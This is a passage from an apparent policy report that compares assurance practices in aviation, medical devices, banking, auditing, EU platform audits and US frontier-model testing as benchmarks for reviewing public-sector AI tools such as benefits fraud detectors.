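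The figure of one in a billion comes from dividing up a larger target. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the aim for all systems together is less than one accident in 10 million hours. A large aircraft is assumed to have about 100 possible failures that could cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion hours. In a fleet of 500 aircraft that each fly 40,000 hours, a failure exactly at the limit would have about a 2% chance of ever happening.

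Testing cannot show such a low rate (see the section on statistical theory), so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of individual parts, which are high enough to measure. If two independent sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This only works if the failures are independent, and the FAA treats several failures as one if the manufacturer cannot show that they are. With rare exceptions, it also rejects any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is.

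The calculation does not work for software, because a program does not wear out and two computers running the same faulty program will make the same mistake on the same input. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible. Manufacturers can instead use *development assurance*, which means planned checks that give adequate confidence that engineers have found and corrected errors in the requirements, the design and the finished system. The checks are stricter when a failure could have worse effects.

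For software, the checks come from DO-178C, a standard that the US industry body RTCA published in 2011. Level A, for software that could cause a catastrophic failure, has 71 objectives, and for 30 of them someone other than the person who did the work must check it. Level D, for software that could cause only minor failures, has 26 objectives. Engineers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and trace the code back to a requirement. Under this rule, the function that New York's medical examiner quietly added to its DNA program would have needed a written requirement and tests.

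Engineers also measure which parts of the code their tests run. Suppose a program allows reverse thrust only if the aircraft is on the ground and either of two pilots pulls a lever. At Level A, the tests must show that each of the three conditions can change the result by itself, which takes at least four tests.

Software that meets Level A still has no measured failure rate, because no method of predicting one was considered reliable enough when the standard was written. The limit of one in a billion therefore applies to failures of the aircraft's systems, and the manufacturer shows only that it developed the software carefully. The best evidence that this care is enough is that investigators have traced very few airliner accidents to coding errors over decades of flying.

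Machine learning fits this approach badly. A neural network's code consists mostly of multiplication and addition and runs almost the same steps for every input, so a handful of tests can exercise nearly all of it. The network's behaviour depends on millions of parameters, and no engineer can trace any one of them to a requirement.

European regulators want evidence about data to fill some of this gap. In November 2025 EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the specifications are meant for AI that assists people or works with them. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation.

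In a 2026 paper for aviation authorities, EASA says it expects robustness tests, monitoring, version control, and checks on how developers collected, selected and labelled their data. Developers must also declare the conditions in which the system will operate and show that it works safely within them. For a system that helps pilots land, these might be daylight and a minimum runway length. The vendor of a fraud-detection tool could similarly list the types of claim and the regions for which it has tested the tool.

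EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the plan for this work, responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Tools used in benefits decisions will also have to meet those requirements, but aviation will probably get more detailed rules from them because EASA is writing for a single industry. The FAA's 2024 AI roadmap distinguishes AI that developers train and then freeze from AI that keeps learning in service. It proposes starting with uses in which a failure would do little harm, but it does not set approval criteria.

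The Boeing 737 MAX shows how much depends on classifying failures correctly. The aircraft had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor reading indicated that it was too high. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation in normal flight and respond within seconds, so it rated this failure as only "major". It also let MCAS rely on one sensor. Boeing later allowed MCAS to move the tail further, and key FAA certification engineers did not learn of the change. Boeing employees had done much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. In 2018 and 2019, false sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights, and 346 people died. The software had done what its requirements specified, so stricter checks on the code would not have helped.

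### Medical devices: clinical evidence or resemblance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes by risk. Manufacturers of most devices in the highest class, such as heart valves, need approval based on clinical evidence. Most devices in the middle class go through an easier process, called 510(k) after a section of the law, in which the manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The two must have the same purpose, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions or make the new device less safe or effective. By January 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices, the great majority through 510(k).

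The FDA has no general error limit, but a trial can have its own. In 2018 the agency authorised a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor. It had no close predecessor, so Michael Abràmoff and colleagues tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care clinics. Experts who had not seen the system's output determined who had the disease. The researchers had set goals of detecting 85% of cases and clearing 82.5% of people without the disease. Among the 819 people with complete results, the system detected 173 of 198 cases (87%) and cleared 556 of the other 621 (90%).

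A good test of a fraud tool would be similar, but fraud is much rarer than eye disease was in this trial. If 1% of claims were fraudulent, the benefits office would have to investigate about 19,800 randomly chosen claims to find 198 frauds.

The 510(k) route saves manufacturers from running a new trial for every small change, but small changes add up. DePuy's ASR XL, a hip implant with a metal ball and socket, reached the US market in 2005 without a clinical trial. Brent Ardaugh and colleagues later traced its chain of comparisons through 95 earlier devices and more than five decades. DePuy recalled the implant in 2010, after British data showed that about one in eight patients had needed another operation within five years. An agency takes a similar risk if it skips its own tests of an AI tool because another agency already uses a similar one.

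US device law has a useful procedure for products that keep changing. Normally a manufacturer needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, it has been able to get such changes approved in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. The plan describes the intended changes, the tests for each, the results a new version must achieve, and the risks. If a retrained model achieves those results, the manufacturer can release it without applying again.

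The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for systems that keep learning, and a US agency could write one into a contract. For example, the contract could let the vendor of the fraud tool retrain it every quarter if each version caught at least 88% of the frauds in a secret test set and flagged no more than 5% of honest claims in any age group. The office would have to replace the test cases regularly, because a vendor that is told every quarter whether it passed will gradually learn what is in the set. The plan also would not reveal new rare failures unless the test set were enormous.

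After a device goes on sale, its manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, usually within 30 days. Hospitals have reporting duties too, and the public can search most of the reports. M-25-21 creates no such public record of people harmed by AI systems. But incident reports depend on somebody noticing the error and blaming the device, which is much more likely with a failed hip implant than with software that overlooked a tumour.

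A product can also reach users without going through these safeguards. Epic sold its original sepsis model without FDA clearance, so the FDA did not examine the model's billing-code definition of sepsis before hospitals relied on it.

### Banks: critics with the power to change a model

Of the four industries, banking is the most like a benefits office. Banks use statistical models to score large numbers of people, and they often buy those models from vendors. The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued the current US guidance, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, in April 2026. It replaced SR 11-7, which had shaped banks' practice since 2011.

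The guidance sets no error limits, so banks choose their own thresholds. A bank normally has reviewers validate a model before its first use. They consider whether the design, assumptions and data make sense. They also compare the model's output with what happened, for example by checking whether about 3% of the borrowers given a 3% risk of default did default. The bank then keeps monitoring the model in case its customers or the market change. In an emergency, the bank can use a model before validation is complete, but it should then limit the model's use or monitor it more closely.

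The idea most worth borrowing is *effective challenge*, which means that a model needs critics with enough expertise to find its weaknesses, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get it changed. The independent reviewer under M-25-21 has no power to get a model changed.

Bank regulators say a bank should validate a vendor's model even if the vendor withholds the code, data or method. The bank should still understand the model's design and development data, and check its predictions against the bank's own results. It can check them for borrowers because it eventually learns which ones defaulted. It never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid, so its records have the same kind of gap as a city's records of fraud investigations.

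The 2026 guidance is milder than SR 11-7, which called for a review of each model at least once a year. Banks can now decide how often to review their models. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Regulators can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

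It also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. KPMG's *Model risk management* (2026) notes that the regulators plan to request information about such systems. Until they issue further guidance, a federal agency that uses a chatbot for a high-impact purpose has more specific instructions for testing it than a bank does.

A bank's reviewers can approve a bad model. In January 2012, nine months after SR 11-7 came out, JPMorgan Chase's reviewers approved a new model for measuring the risk of a huge credit derivatives position, which eventually lost the bank more than $6 billion. They had done little testing, and the office that held the position was over its risk limit and wanted the model quickly. The new model roughly halved the reported risk. It ran partly on spreadsheets into which staff copied figures by hand, and one formula divided by the sum of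 two numbers instead of their average, which made the market look less volatile than it was.

### Company accounts: assurance, sampling and liability

Auditing standards define how much confidence an auditor's opinion on company accounts expresses. *Reasonable assurance* is a high but not absolute level. The auditor gathers enough evidence to state that the accounts give a fair picture "in all material respects". *Limited assurance*, which is common for quarterly figures, requires much less work, mainly questioning management and comparing figures. The auditor states only that nothing has come to light to suggest a material error.

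Public bodies could use this distinction for AI. An official who reads an impact assessment and finds no gaps provides limited assurance at best. Yet an agency may list the system as "independently reviewed", just as it would if someone had rerun the tests.

An error is *material* if it could influence people who rely on the accounts. Auditors often start from about 5% of pre-tax profit, but a smaller error can be material if, for example, it turns a loss into a profit.

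Some auditors then choose their sample size using the same arithmetic as the 3/n rule. Suppose customers owe a company $500 million, and an overstatement of $5 million, or 1%, would be material. The auditor treats the total as 500 million separate dollars, draws 300 of them at random and checks the invoices they belong to. If all are correct, the auditor can be 95% confident that the overstatement is below 1%. An auditor who has found the company's internal controls reliable can check fewer invoices, much as a strong prior reduces the number of clean tests needed in Bayesian inference.

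Materiality works less well for decisions about individuals. A few wrong invoices make almost no difference to an investor who owns a share of the company. But a benefits tool that handles 99% of the money correctly could still have wrongly cut off hundreds of families. Reporting a material error in the total may also lead to little change. Britain's public auditor, for example, has qualified the Department for Work and Pensions' accounts every year since 1988–89 because of fraud and error in benefit payments.

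Company auditors have stricter independence rules than most people who check public-sector AI. Under the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an accounting firm may not do most kinds of consulting for a listed company it audits, and the partner in charge must change after five years. A public oversight board inspects the firms' work. If a share offering includes false accounts that an auditor approved, investors can sue the auditor, which must then prove it took reasonable care.

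Congress passed the act after the energy company Enron collapsed. In 2000, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services.

Independence rules don't help if auditors fail to check the evidence at its source. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion supposedly held in Asian bank accounts probably did not exist. The Financial Times reported that its auditor, EY, had relied for three years on documents from Wirecard and a trustee without asking the bank directly. A US agency takes the same kind of risk when it accepts results from a test the vendor ran.

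### Platform audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU has extended this kind of audit to opaque algorithms. Its Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor must give reasonable assurance on each obligation, and can test a recommendation algorithm as well as read documents about it. A firm cannot do the audit if it sold the platform related services in the previous year, if it has already audited the platform for ten years in a row, or if its fee depends on the result. The platform must publish the report. If the opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to act on the auditor's recommendations or explain why it has not.

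The first audit reports on online platforms came out in late 2024. Auditors can check specific duties, such as giving users a reason when a platform removes their post. They have more trouble with the duty to reduce "systemic risks", for example to elections, because no accepted standard defines how much reduction is enough. Auditors often have to start from the platform's own benchmarks, so they may give a high level of assurance that a company met a standard it chose for itself.

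An auditor of Amsterdam's welfare model would have had this problem with fairness, because the city chose how to measure it, but less trouble with the error rates.

### Government tests of frontier models

The United States has also begun testing *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models, before their release. In May 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). A White House executive order from June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers can give the government access to a covered model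 for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

Officials finished the details of the voluntary AI testing framework in August but kept most of them secret. A White House official did not immediately say which metrics the government would use or how it would report the results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). The White House does not plan to publish the framework (Axios, *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026), and the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). In mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered (Conner, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, 2026). The Federation of American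 Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it (*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). It proposes that federally funded research centres with no financial stake in the developers assess the standard.

Critics also doubt that the tests are voluntary. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, and Anthropic took them offline. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its new model to customers the administration had approved (O'Brien, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). OpenAI released the model broadly in July, after the government agreed. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that other developers will now treat the government's requests as orders. The think tank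 often criticizes the administration, but the sequence of events supports its reading.

The US government has been more flexible about foreign testers. In October, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cited a report that the administration had dropped its request that developers withhold unreleased models from Britain's AI Security Institute.

A benefits office can learn very little from the US tests, because they measure whether a model can break into computers, which has almost nothing to do with whether it judges a claim correctly.

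### How the regimes compare

| | Numerical target | Examiner's independence | Access | Changes | Monitoring | If an approval was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aircraft** | About one per billion flight hours for each catastrophic failure; none for software | Government, with some work by company staff | Designs, code and test records | Regulator approves design changes | Fault reports and accident investigations | Grounding, lawsuits, prosecution |
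| **Medical devices (US)** | None in general; trials can set goals | Government | Mainly the manufacturer's evidence | New clearance or a pre-approved plan | Reports of deaths, injuries and some malfunctions | Recall, lawsuits |
| **Bank models (US)** | Bank's own thresholds | Expert critics, often bank staff | Full for own models, limited for vendors' | Bank decides when to revalidate | Comparison with outcomes | Bank bears the loss; regulators can act |
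| **Company accounts** | Materiality, often about 5% of profit | Outside firm, paid by the company | All relevant records | New audit every year | Quarterly reviews | Investors can sue the auditor |
| **Large platforms (EU)** | None | Outside firm, paid by the platform | Data, staff and algorithms | New audit every year | Yearly risk assessment | Platform may face a fine of up to 6% of turnover |
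| **Frontier models (US)** | Classified | Security agencies | Model, for up to 30 days | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| **US agencies** | None | Internal reviewer without a veto | Outputs or vendor-run results can suffice | Scheduled reassessment | Required | Agency fixes the system or stops using it |
| **Canadian departments** | None | No outside expert at Level I, two at Level IV | Right to test licensed software | Updated questionnaire | Required | Administrative measures |
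| **High-risk systems (EU)** | Provider's own thresholds | Mostly self-assessment | Provider has full access | New assessment for substantial changes | Provider monitors and reports serious incidents | Correction, withdrawal, fines |

The written public-sector rules on monitoring look fairly similar to the others. The sectors differ much more in who bears the consequences of a wrong approval. JPMorgan lost its own money, and Boeing could not deliver its best-selling aircraft for many months, but when MiDAS falsely accused people of fraud, the people accused bore the consequences.

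### Whether public decisions should meet these standards

A US bank regulator would expect a large bank to validate a credit model it bought before using it to reject loan applications. A state can stop a family's only income based on a similar model that has had less scrutiny, and the family cannot take its claim elsewhere. This is a strong argument for holding public bodies to at least the same standard. Several of the older methods would also cost little because they require no extra tests. An agency can classify errors by the harm they do, set limits before testing, and give its reviewer the power to delay a launch.

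The main objection is that the older standards rely on evidence that public decisions lack. Engineers know how metal fatigues and have decades of service records for their parts. A crash is unmistakable, and investigators usually publish the cause. Experts can look at a photograph of an eye and largely agree on the diagnosis, and an auditor can ask a customer whether a debt exists. Public authorities seldom have such a clear way to check a finding of fraud or a forecast of reoffending. Just Security makes a related point about comparing frontier AI with drug approval, arguing that a model with billions of parameters is very different from a discrete compound with a known formula, which scientists can test.

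An aircraft maker can spread the cost of meeting DO-178C over hundreds of sales, but Rotterdam's model scored about 30,000 people in a single city. A city that could not afford such checks would go back to its caseworkers, who may also be biased, as Amsterdam's were.

These are good reasons not to copy the aircraft target of one in a billion, but weaker reasons to reject everything else. Banks validate their models even though they don't learn the outcome for people they turn down. Aviation regulators turned to development assurance because they had no reliable way to predict software failures.

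The rule against single catastrophic failures could apply even to a completely opaque system. For the benefits office, it would mean that no single mistake, by the tool or by a caseworker, could stop a family's income. A review of MiDAS's design would have shown that it didn't meet this standard, because it treated a failure to respond as proof of fraud. By the FAA's definition of independence, a caseworker who reads only the tool's summary of a claim isn't an independent check, since an error in the summary would also mislead the caseworker.

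Splitting the risk between two checks also makes it easier to test. Suppose the office decides that mistaken identity should wrongly stop a family's income in no more than 1 in 100,000 decisions, or 20 of its 2 million a year. Showing this directly would take 300,000 tests without a mistake. But the two checks together meet the limit if the tool makes the mistake in at most 1 in 1,000 claims and the caseworkers miss at most 1 in 100 of those mistakes. Showing both rates, each at 95% confidence, takes about 3,000 claims without a mistake by the tool and 300 planted mistakes that the caseworkers all catch.

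The planted mistakes would have to be as hard to spot as the tool's real ones. If the tool mostly confuses people who share a name and a date of birth, caseworkers may well confuse them too, and a test with easier mistakes would make their check look far better than it is.
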